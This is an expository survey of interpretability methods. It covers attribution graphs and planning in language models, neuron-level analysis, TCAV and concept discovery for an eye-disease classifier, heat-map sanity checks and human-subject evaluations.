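Each feature reads from one layer but can write to that layer and all later ones. This shortens the graph when a model strengthens the same information over several layers. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a seven-step path of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features in the first layer. The shorter path is easier to read, but it can hide a real sequence of steps. The ordinary transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other in turn, which the cross-layer graph did not show.

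The researchers build a replacement model by substituting the transcoder for all the feed-forward layers. The transcoder imitates those layers imperfectly, so for each prompt they measure the difference between $\hat y^\ell$ and $y^\ell$ at every layer and position and add it back as an error term. The replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The error terms have no readable meaning, and the graph doesn't show where they come from.

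Next, the researchers freeze attention. They keep the attention weights that the original model computed on this prompt, along with the scaling factors that it uses to normalise its activations. The direct influence of one feature on another is then linear, and the link from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}.$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation. The weight $w_{s \to t}$ measures how much of the source's output, after passing through the running total and the frozen heads, matches the input the target responds to. The weight is fixed for a given prompt. Suppose a feature for rhymes with "it" has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "rabbit" feature, while another feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of −0.2 to the same "rabbit" feature. Their links are 2 and −0.6, so the "rabbit" feature receives a total of 1.4. It would be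 active with a threshold of 1 but not with a threshold of 1.5.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute size of each link and rescale the links into each node so that they add up to 1. If $M$ is the matrix of these rescaled links, the influence of every node on every other along paths of any length is

$$B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \dots = (I - M)^{-1} - I,$$

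where $M^2$ covers paths of two links, $M^3$ paths of three, and so on. Removing the nodes and links with little influence on the output typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and the share of the behaviour explained by only 20%.

A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes, so researchers label each feature by reading texts that activate it, then group similar features by hand. For one prompt, they grouped three features that respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, because only its first letter, D, mattered there. Ameisen and colleagues also tried grouping features automatically, but this didn't produce all the groups they needed.

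The finished graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues suppress or boost a group of features in the original model and check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts. Their technique holds features before a chosen layer at fixed values, which guarantees some agreement with the graph. They therefore treat changes in the original model's output as the most important evidence.

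### The planned word

In the attribution graph for "rabbit", an important group of features was active at the line break. Features active on "it" activated features for words that rhyme with "it", which then activated features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit". These candidate features promoted the final word.

Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injected one for "green", which they had found in another poem. They tried this at each position in the text, and the final word changed only when they did it at the line break.

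The planned word also affected the words before it. In the graph for "like", the "rabbit" features promoted features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model used wording that led to "habit" instead.

For a broader test, the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" at the planning position in a random sample of 25 poems. The new line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model had originally written "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit", "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Neither ending rhymes with "light", so the experiment shows that these features can control which word ends a line, even when that word breaks the rhyme, but not how often the model plans without intervention.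 The researchers found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder lacked the right features or because the model had not planned.

### What the graph leaves out

The published examples are cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases the graphs captured only a small fraction of the mechanism.

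One reason is that the replacement model is a rough copy. When Ameisen and colleagues ran it without error terms for an 18-layer research model, the best version chose the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. The test was fairly hard because it used only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The transcoder's reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the research model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. On an unusual prompt, error terms can dominate the graph. When a user asked for malware in scrambled capitals and the model refused, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace the cause of the refusal.

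Freezing attention hides more of the computation. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph links the earlier "Sally" to the answer but doesn't show why a head attended there, which is the interesting step. Similarly, the graph for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War showed that the model picked "B" because of a feature marking the correct option, but not how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Older methods could explain the "Aunt Sally" case, so Ameisen and colleagues admit that their method might be a kind of regression. It would have the same problem with GPT-2's name circuit, which consists mostly of steps that direct attention away from the repeated name.

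The graph also shows only active features, so it leaves out those that another feature has suppressed, even though that suppression may be why the model gave its answer. A feature can be narrower than its label suggests. For example, the researchers wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all 12.

In a more systematic check of the links by Ameisen and colleagues, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the real model. One layer after such a change, the replacement model's response pointed in roughly the same direction as the original's (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew over later layers. The graph is therefore more reliable for individual links than for long chains of them.

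### Planning in open models

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for the same behaviour in open models. Ameisen had also co-led the work on attribution graphs, so this was not a fully independent check, but it used a stricter definition. A model plans a word only if it has an internal representation of that word which meets two conditions:

1. Forward planning: the representation causes the model to produce the word at least two tokens later.
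2. Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to write a context that suits the word.

Being able to read a future word from a model's activations is not enough to satisfy either condition. A model might represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "The capital of Texas", and this might cause it to say "Austin" two words later. But it would have written the "is" in between anyway, so there is no backward planning.

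Hanna and Ameisen built attribution graphs for five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In their simplest task, a model had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "a" or "an". The right choice is "an" because the word after it is "accountant". All five models usually chose "a" where it was right. The two smallest always chose "a", and only the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

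The graphs contained features for the planned word, such as "accountant", which activated features for the article. Setting the planning features to zero made the models worse at using "an" but had almost no effect on "a", the more common article. Boosting them to five times their usual strength produced many more correct uses of "an", even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which often got it wrong without the boost. Both effects were much weaker when the researchers held the other features fixed, so the planning features worked partly through those features. The researchers found similar planning for "is" and "are" before a number, but had less success with the Spanish articles "el" and "la".

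The results for poetry were different. Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 first lines and had each model write the second. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time. It usually began the line with little planning, then used attention near the end to retrieve the rhyming sound from the first line.

To test for forward planning, the researchers suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and boosted those for another sound. The larger models then produced the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, so they met the first condition. To test the second condition, the researchers removed the last word from both the original line and the altered one, then had the model complete each while still steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme equally often in both, so the altered wording did not lead up to that rhyme any better than the original wording did.

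This also makes the evidence from Claude look a little weaker. Lindsey and colleagues infer backward planning largely from changes to the wording before the final word, and in Qwen-3 such changes occurred without clear backward planning. But some of Claude's altered lines do lead up to their endings, as the mention of a meadow does to "green". The two models may differ in ability. In Qwen-3, Hanna and Ameisen found occasional features that prepared short phrases such as "in the night", and these were more useful in larger models.

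### Features near the threshold

In November 2026, Karl Li's *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* tested a different weakness. An attribution graph includes only features that were active before an intervention, but the intervention can activate others. Li defines a feature's margin as its distance from switching on or off. In the worked example above, a "rabbit" feature that receives 1.4 and has a threshold of 1.5 needs only another 0.1 to switch on. Its activation would then jump from 0 to about 1.5, a change the graph would not show.

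Li mostly studied sparse autoencoders in Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters. Each autoencoder keeps the 16 features with the highest scores at each position and sets the other 32,752 to zero. Across five pairs of autoencoders in neighbouring layers, zeroing one feature changed which features the next layer's autoencoder kept in 74% to 89% of cases.

For the main pair, the standard graph's predictions of the new activations had a median error of 0.739, on a scale where 0 is perfect and predicting no change scores 1. Li then used the same links to update the scores of all the features, active or not, and selected the top 16 again, which reduced the error to 0.121. In a pair of autoencoders without such a cutoff, where features fade in gradually from zero, the error was much smaller to begin with and fell from 0.075 to 0.022.

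The corrected graph predicted the features better than the standard graph did, but it was worse at predicting the model's output. Li used both sets of predicted activations to estimate how an intervention would change the model's preference for the correct verb form. The average error was 0.146 logits with the standard graph and 0.285 with the corrected one. Predicting no change gave an error of 0.237. Features that switch on or off greatly change the autoencoder's reconstruction, but in the real model a change in the reconstruction error cancels part of that effect.

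A related experiment suggests that the cutoff also affects which features researchers see. Li tried to rebuild one autoencoder's graph from the graph of a second, which was trained from different random starting values. The score was 0.85 out of 1 when the second graph kept all its features, but 0.47 when it kept only the active ones. Restoring the 10% of inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the loss.

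It is unclear how much of this applies to Claude. The JumpReLU features in its transcoder also jump at a threshold, but Li did not test that type of feature and used only tiny models. The rhyme experiments are less vulnerable to this problem than the graph is. Lindsey and colleagues injected a word and read what the real model wrote, so the 70% success rate does not depend on the graph's predictions.

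### The return to single neurons

This machinery would be less necessary if neurons were readable, and in October 2026 Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they mostly are. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find some of the original evidence for superposition. The essay reinterprets that evidence, which came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. A famous neuron in that network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detected a V shape shared by both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage.

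Cammarata also retrained the network with an improved design. Almost no neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were in the new version. The essay estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Many neurons that appear to mix unrelated ideas are extending a single one. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later also "do it yourself".

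The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits. Cammarata warns that it depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the auditor includes. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' workings.

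Anthropic published more controlled evidence a month later. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron adds to the model's running total, as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds to questions about a password-cracking program and about the author of a Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, since the program is called John the Ripper. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a narrower claim than Cammarata's, because a neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions. They also found that individual facts are usually spread over many neurons, generally ones with related meanings.

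In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did but were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

The evidence conflicts on whether transcoders are better than neurons for tracing circuits. Ameisen and colleagues compared the two, ignoring weak activations, and found transcoders substantially better on interpretability and accuracy. But in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of units as the features of sparse autoencoders, and traced circuits through neurons directly. Ameisen and colleagues also noted that the later steps of their method work with neurons. A graph built from neurons avoids a transcoder's reconstruction errors, but freezing attention would still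 hide why a head attends where it does.

The number of neurons may be a bigger obstacle. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, describes neurons as sparse, predictable and easy to summarise. In one Qwen model, each layer's selected blocks contain 4,096 neurons, and keeping only the 320 most active for each token raised the model's prediction loss by just 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026), measures how many neurons 23 open models need to stay within the same rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about 20 times as many per token as the smallest.

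## Images: testing an eye-disease classifier for medical concepts

Diabetic retinopathy is a complication of diabetes that damages the retina and can lead to blindness. Doctors grade it from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most severe) by checking photographs of the retina for signs such as microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels. A neural network can learn to assign the same grades from the pixels without a description of microaneurysms. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) tested whether one such network relied on the signs that doctors use. It introduced a method called Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which many later concept methods build on.

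The more common way to explain an image classifier is a heat map, also called a saliency map, which colours each pixel according to its attribution score. It shows where the important pixels are but not what the network recognised there. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a map that highlights an animal's ear without showing whether the network responded to a pointed tip or a broad base. A heat map also covers only one picture, so finding out whether ears matter for cats in general would mean looking through many maps and judging by eye.

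### Heat maps from untrained networks

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether heat maps depend on what a network has learned. In one test, they replaced the parameters of Inception v3, a trained image classifier, with random numbers, one block at a time from the output back to the input. After 17 steps, nothing it had learned was left. In another test, they trained a new network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network could only guess on new images. If a heat map explains what a network has learned, it should change a great deal in both tests.

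Maps of the plain gradient changed, and so did maps from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to combine the outputs of the last convolutional layer into a coarse map of important regions. But guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, gave almost the same map however many layers were random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation maps together, failed in the same way. Such maps can't help anyone find a fault in a trained network, because they look almost the same for an untrained one.

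Integrated gradients and input times gradient had mixed results. With several blocks randomised, their maps still showed the outline of a bird. But the signs of the scores had become random, so the ranking of pixels from most negative to most positive had almost no correlation with the original ranking. Both methods multiply a gradient by pixel values, so shapes from the input image can appear in the map. Someone looking at the map would notice the bird and could easily miss the random signs.

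Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in an image without using a trained model. Its output looked strikingly similar to some of the heat maps. Viewers often expect the evidence to be at an object's edges, so they can mistake such a picture for an explanation.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), a reply to *Sanity Checks*, reports that the results of the randomisation test depend on the task. It used pictures with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed the test on these pictures, so it gave no reason to prefer either. A picture of a single object leaves little else for a map to highlight, which may partly explain the original failures.

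### From example images to a concept vector

TCAV doesn't score pixels. It estimates whether the network would favour a class more if its activations moved towards those typical of a concept. The procedure is:

1. Collect images that show the concept $C$, such as microaneurysms, and a set of random images.
2. Run both sets through the trained network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. Its boundary is a flat surface, and the concept activation vector $v_C$ is the vector of length 1 at right angles to it, pointing towards the concept images.
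4. For each image $x$ of the class $k$ under study, compute how fast the network's score for that class rises as the activations move along $v_C$.
5. Count the share of images for which it rises.
6. Repeat with other random images to check that the result is not due to chance.

For step 4, let $h(x)$ be the activations at the chosen layer, and let $g_k$ be the rest of the network, which turns them into the logit for class $k$. The directional derivative is

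$$S_{C,k}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{g_k\big(h(x) + \epsilon v_C\big) - g_k\big(h(x)\big)}{\epsilon} = \nabla g_k\big(h(x)\big) \cdot v_C.$$

If $X_k$ is the set of images of class $k$, the TCAV score in step 5 is

$$\text{TCAV}_{C,k} = \frac{\big|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k}(x) > 0\}\big|}{|X_k|}.$$

Suppose the layer has only two activations, which average $(4, 5)$ for images with microaneurysms and $(1, 1)$ for random images. A common shortcut is to skip the classifier and subtract the second average from the first. This gives $(3, 4)$, and dividing by its length of 5 gives $v_C = (0.6, 0.8)$. Suppose also that the gradients of the grade-1 logit for four grade-1 images are $(2, 1)$, $(1, -0.5)$, $(-1, 2)$ and $(0.5, -1)$. Their dot products with $v_C$ are 2.0, 0.2, 1.0 and −0.5. Three of the four are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75.

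A score near 1 means the concept pushes almost all the images towards the class, and a score near 0 means it pushes almost all of them away. A score of about 0.5 suggests no consistent effect. The score ignores the size of the effect, so an image with an effect of 0.2 counts as much as one with an effect of 2.0.

Step 6 is necessary because any collection of images produces a vector, even if the images have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues typically trained 500 classifiers, each with a different random set, and kept a concept only if its scores differed from 0.5 by more than chance would explain. Some versions of the test compare the scores with those of vectors built from random images alone. In one layer of a standard image classifier, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed this test. Among the results that passed, "striped" was always the most important concept.

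Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV on a task where they roughly knew the right answer. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written on each picture. The captions were always correct for one network and less reliable for the others. To find out which networks relied on the captions, the researchers measured accuracy on pictures without them. All four networks still recognised cabs well, and TCAV gave the picture of the cab a higher score than the caption. For cucumbers, reliance on the picture varied between networks, and the TCAV scores rose and fell with it.

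### Concept scores by disease grade

In the slides *Interpretability beyond feature attribution*, Kim reports that the retinopathy network was 85% accurate. A doctor advised the researchers on which signs belonged to which grade, and they reported scores for grades 4 and 1.

For grade 4, the concept scores mostly matched the doctor's judgment. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) lists the high-scoring concepts as laser scars, bleeding in front of the retina or into the gel that fills the eye, and the growth of new vessels and fibrous tissue. Venous beading, which the doctor did not associate with this grade, had a low score. Laser scars come from treatment, so the network was using signs of earlier treatment as well as signs of the disease.

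Microaneurysms had a high score for grade 1, as they should. But so did HMA, a concept that the researchers describe as aneurysms and that is more typical of grade 2. The network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, and Kim and colleagues consider the high HMA score consistent with this error. The doctor said she would like to tell the network to give HMA less weight at grade 1.

However, the TCAV score does not explain the error by itself. A high score for grade 1 means that HMA raises the grade-1 logit. That effect alone would make the network mistake grade 2 for grade 1, which is the opposite error. To explain the actual mistakes, we would also need to know how much HMA raises the grade-2 logit.

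Storås and Sundgaard (2024), in *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*, repeated the exercise on public data and covered all four grades of disease. They trained a convolutional network on more than 33,800 photographs. It was right 81.2% of the time, but its average accuracy across the five grades (the four disease grades plus healthy) was only 62.3%, because most photographs showed healthy eyes. For each concept, they used 45 images that showed it and 20 sets of 45 images that did not. They then computed TCAV scores on 50 test images per grade.

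| Grade | High scores in Kim and colleagues | High scores in Storås and Sundgaard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (mild) | Microaneurysms, HMA | Microaneurysms |
| 2 (moderate) | Not reported | Abnormal small vessels, soft exudates, microaneurysms |
| 3 (severe) | Not reported | Microaneurysms, haemorrhages, hard and soft exudates, abnormal small vessels |
| 4 (proliferative) | Laser scars, bleeding in front of the retina or into the gel, new vessels | New vessels, then hard exudates and haemorrhages |

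These results largely match the diagnostic guidelines, in which microaneurysms are the only sign of grade 1 and new vessels appear only at grade 4. The exception is grade 2, where abnormal small vessels ranked highest even though they mainly indicate grade 3. Storås and Sundgaard found several grade-2 photographs in the data that contained such vessels, so the network may have learned this association from its training images.

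Agreement with the guidelines makes the explanations plausible, in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, but doesn't prove them faithful. The pictures without captions gave an independent check on what the network used, but the retinopathy studies had no equivalent. Storås and Sundgaard didn't ask eye doctors whether the scores were useful, which they name as the next step.

### Choosing the concepts beforehand

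TCAV can test only the concepts its user thinks of. If the retinopathy network relied on a camera artefact, for example, testing for medical signs would not reveal it. Adding a concept takes little work, though, because the network needs no retraining and need not have seen a label for the concept. To test whether a network associated dumbbells with arms, Kim and colleagues collected 30 pictures of each concept from a search engine. "Arms" was the most important of the concepts they tried.

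Labeled examples of medical concepts are harder to get because an expert has to label them. Only one dataset covered all six of Storås and Sundgaard's signs. Of its 1,842 photographs, only 159 showed abnormal small vessels and 49 showed new vessels.

Images showing subtle signs may also be hard to separate from other images. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) studied a network that detected melanoma, a skin cancer. They built vectors for clinical concepts and for three possible distractions, including a ruler. With random images as the negative set, the classifiers for the clinical concepts were only 50–65% accurate, which is little better than guessing. Using images in which experts had marked the sign as absent raised this to 60–75%. The classifiers for the distractions reached 80–90%. TCAV may therefore be better at finding unwanted shortcuts that someone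 thinks to test for than at confirming that a network uses subtle medical knowledge.

An alternative is to build the concepts into the network. A concept bottleneck model first predicts which signs are present, then uses only those predictions to determine the grade. A doctor can correct a sign that the model missed and see the grade change. When Storås and Sundgaard corrected the signs on misclassified images, average accuracy across the grades rose from 56.0% to 69.4%. But in practice a doctor wouldn't know which images were misclassified, and correcting signs across the whole test set raised accuracy only to 59.0%.

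The bottleneck model also needs training images labelled with both the grade and every sign, so Storås and Sundgaard could train the six-sign version on only one dataset. Its accuracy on the combined test set was 24.8%, compared with 81.2% for the ordinary network. They concluded that TCAV is the better compromise until larger labelled datasets exist.

### Overlapping concepts, layers and example sets

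Concepts that occur together can end up with nearly the same vector. Nicolson and colleagues showed this with artificial images of coloured, textured shapes. They trained a network to detect striped triangles of any colour. When colours and shapes were independent, only "striped" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores across several layers. When triangles were the only shape that could be red, "red" also scored high. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, so it probably didn't use redness, and "red" scored high because its vector partly represented "triangle".

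This matters for retinopathy because severely damaged eyes tend to have several signs at once. Kim and colleagues recommend relative vectors, for which the classifier learns to separate one concept from related ones instead of from random images. They used them in many of their experiments, including the one on retinopathy. Storås and Sundgaard balanced the other signs between their positive and negative sets. Both precautions should help, but only with overlaps the researcher knows about. Nicolson and colleagues suggest measuring the angles between concept vectors to find overlaps the researcher doesn't know about.

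The choice of layer can reverse a conclusion. In one of Nicolson and colleagues' networks, the concept "cross" had a positive influence on a class at one layer and a negative one at the next. The classifiers for shapes were more than 93% accurate at every layer, so poor vectors don't obviously explain the reversal. The researchers suspect that different layers represent different aspects of the same concept.

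To find out how common such conflicts are, they scored each pair of concept and class by

$$\left|\,2\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right|,$$

where $p$ is the share of layers in which the TCAV score is above the level for random vectors. If all the layers agree, the result is 1. If three out of four agree, it is 0.5, and if they split evenly, it is 0. The average was 0.84 for the artificial images and 0.87 for ResNet-50 on photographs. Complete disagreement was rare, at 5.5% and 2.1% of cases, but 23% and 14% scored 0.5 or less. Nicolson and colleagues therefore advise testing several layers, whereas Storås and Sundgaard used only one, the last block before the output.

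Results also vary with the choice of random images. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved that, under mild conditions, the variance of a concept vector falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random images, so using ten times as many reduces the variance to a tenth. They confirmed this in experiments on images, tables, text and models that combine images with text, so both TCAV and this weakness extend beyond images.

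The TCAV score often stays unstable even when the vector stabilizes. In the example above, suppose a different random set tilts the vector from $(0.6, 0.8)$ to about $(0.4, 0.92)$. The second image's value changes from 0.2 to −0.06, and the score falls from 0.75 to 0.5. When an image's value is this close to zero, small changes to the vector can keep changing its sign. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend splitting a fixed supply of random images into several runs and averaging the scores, because the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs.

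Averaging over random sets can't correct for an unusual choice of concept images. Wenkmann and Garreau cite a 2023 study by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which vectors for the same concept sometimes pointed in very different directions when learned from different datasets. A microaneurysm vector learned from images taken with one hospital's camera may not match one learned from another's.

### Concepts found without labels

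Some methods extract concepts from the network's activations instead of relying on guesses. ACE, an early example, cuts images into segments and groups those that produce similar activations. It must fill the area around each segment with a plain colour, which creates the kind of unnatural input that misled the classifiers in Jain and colleagues' experiments.

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, use rectangular crops instead, since many networks already see such crops during training. They take images that the network assigned to one class, including wrongly assigned ones, and collect the activations of the crops in a matrix $A$ with one row per crop. They then look for two smaller matrices without negative entries whose product is as close as possible to $A$:

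$$(U, W) = \underset{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0}{\arg\min}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert A - UW^{\mathsf T} \rVert_F^2$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept vector, and each row of $U$ lists how much of each concept a crop contains. For example, if two concept vectors are $(2, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, a crop with activations $(6, 3)$ contains 1.5 units of the first and 3 of the second. Since no entry in $U$ or $W$ can be negative, one concept can't cancel out another. A person works out what each concept means by looking at the crops that contain the most of it.

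If a concept remains unclear, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops where it is strongest and repeats the factorisation at an earlier layer, where the network may not yet have merged the concept's parts. This also reduces the need to choose a single layer.

A concept that people recognise may still have no effect on the prediction, so CRAFT measures its importance separately. It multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1 and records the output $Y$. The importance of concept $i$ is its total Sobol index,

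$$S_i^T = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)},$$

where $M_{\sim i}$ stands for the random multipliers of all the other concepts. The index is the share of the variation in the output that remains, on average, when only concept $i$ can vary. If the output were $3M_1 + M_2$, for instance, the indices would be 0.9 and 0.1. Fel and colleagues tested this ranking on more than 100,000 images by deleting concepts in order of importance. The output fell faster than when they used TCAV's ranking, which relies on gradients and is noisier in layers far from the output.

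In one example, ResNet-50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. An ordinary heat map didn't explain the mistake. CRAFT found two influential concepts, which the researchers named "dirt" and "ski pants", and mapped where each appeared. Pictures of shovels often include people clearing snow, so the network apparently mistook the spacesuit for winter clothing.

More recent work applies sparse autoencoders to vision transformers. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) describes 32,000 learned features from DINOv2, a general-purpose image model. The model relied on different features for different tasks. It used features that detect boundaries to mark the outlines of objects, and three types of visual cue that also appear in research on human and animal vision to estimate depth.

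For classification, the model used some features that the researchers call "Elsewhere" concepts, which are active everywhere in the picture except on the object. A heat map of such a feature would highlight the background, so a viewer who wasn't told what the feature represents might wrongly conclude that the model was ignoring the object.

Other learned features in DINOv2 don't match everyday categories. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) extracted 16,000 features from the model. It describes one group for parts of animals' faces, such as ears and cheeks, but also a more abstract group for "under", which responds to the lower regions of things as different as birds, zebras and aeroplanes. Someone choosing concepts for TCAV would be unlikely to think of "under". *Into the Rabbit Hull* also reports that DINOv2's representations are partly dense, which casts some doubt on the assumption that a few active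 features can describe each image.

### Experiments with human participants

Discovered concepts are useful only if people can recognise them. Fel and colleagues showed volunteers five image crops, four from one concept and one from another, and asked them to find the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The 36 machine-learning experts were right 70% of the time and the 37 non-experts 61%. With the narrower concepts from earlier layers, accuracy rose to 75% and 67%, though the increase was statistically significant only for the non-experts.

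*ConEx* (2026) describes a newer test of the same kind. Participants see an image with one concept highlighted and choose the best match from five candidate explanations for the same class. They also describe in one or two words each concept they recognise. If the concepts are clear, people's descriptions should be similar for the same concept and differ between concepts.

Recognising a concept doesn't guarantee understanding the network. To test understanding, Kim and colleagues showed 50 online workers heat maps from two of the networks trained on captioned pictures and asked whether the picture or the caption had mattered more. The workers were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. TCAV did identify the more important concept in these networks, but the workers never saw its scores,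 so the experiment doesn't show that the scores would have helped them.

Colin and colleagues designed a more demanding test and recruited 1,150 online participants. Each person saw five images with the network's predictions and one type of explanation, then predicted the network's answers for seven new images without any explanation. They did this three times. The experiment included three tasks:

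- **Husky or wolf:** the network relied on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal.
- **Leaves:** the network distinguished two plant families that non-experts can't easily tell apart.
- **Foxes:** the network often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and participants had to work out when.

In the animal tasks, the network had got half the examples wrong, so knowing the animals helped little. About 240 people per task passed the screening, roughly 30 for each type of explanation.

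Colin and colleagues tested only heat maps. Fel and colleagues later tested ACE and CRAFT with the same procedure and compared the results with the earlier scores. The table gives the average percentage of correct predictions over the three rounds for some of the methods.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Plain gradient | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
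| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |
| ACE concepts | 71.0 | 78.6 | 47.0 |
| CRAFT concepts only | 84.8 | 84.6 | 52.8 |
| CRAFT concepts with a map for each | 94.5 | 86.1 | 52.2 |

CRAFT had a clear advantage in the husky task, but much of that advantage came from combining concepts with maps. The concepts alone were only slightly better than Grad-CAM, which is understandable because the network relied on the wrong part of the image, and a heat map can show that. In the leaf task, full CRAFT was only about one point ahead of SmoothGrad, and the concepts alone did no better than the plain gradient. Grad-CAM beat ACE in all three tasks.

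Colin and colleagues found a weak, possibly negative relationship between a heat map's score on an erasure test and its usefulness to people. Some of the methods that scored best on erasure were among the least useful in the husky and leaf tasks.

On the fox task, all six heat-map methods that Colin and colleagues tested scored higher than ACE and both versions of CRAFT, although none was clearly better than no explanation. In the last round, participants shown input-times-gradient heat maps were right 62.6% of the time, compared with 58.8% for those given no explanation and 49.4% for those given the full version of CRAFT.

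Colin and colleagues had suggested that heat maps failed on foxes because they show where to look but not what to look for. They found that heat maps were less useful when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked alike, as they do in the two foxes. CRAFT was designed to show what to look for, so it should have helped if that were the main problem. Either the network did not use CRAFT's concepts to separate the two foxes, or participants could not use them to predict the network's mistakes.

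## Audio: finding the concepts a speech model uses

Parkinson's disease often affects speech early on, for example by making the voice quieter or breathier. A neural network can learn to detect the disease from a recording, but its evidence can be harder to point to than a microaneurysm in a photograph of the retina, because a breathy voice is breathy throughout the recording. In *From Black Box to Biomarker*, Plantinga, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to find out which properties of the voice one such network had learned to use.

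Individual input features do little to explain an audio model, because a single waveform sample or spectrogram cell means almost nothing to a listener. The network may not need any particular sample either. When Becker and colleagues set random samples to zero, their gender classifier's accuracy began to fall only once 60% of the signal was gone. Many sounds also have no everyday name, so listeners may struggle to describe the evidence even when they can hear it.

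### Heat maps on spectrograms

Becker and colleagues made their maps with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts with the network's output score and passes it back one layer at a time. Each unit divides its share among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\, R_j$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is what unit $i$ contributed to unit $j$, and $R_j$ is unit $j$'s share of the score. If a unit with a share of 6 received contributions of 2 and 1, it passes back 4 and 2. The same recording gave different maps for the digit network and the gender network. The gender map was concentrated at low frequencies, where the pitch of a voice lies. This gave the researchers the idea of rescaling the frequency axis to test whether the gender network relied on pitch.

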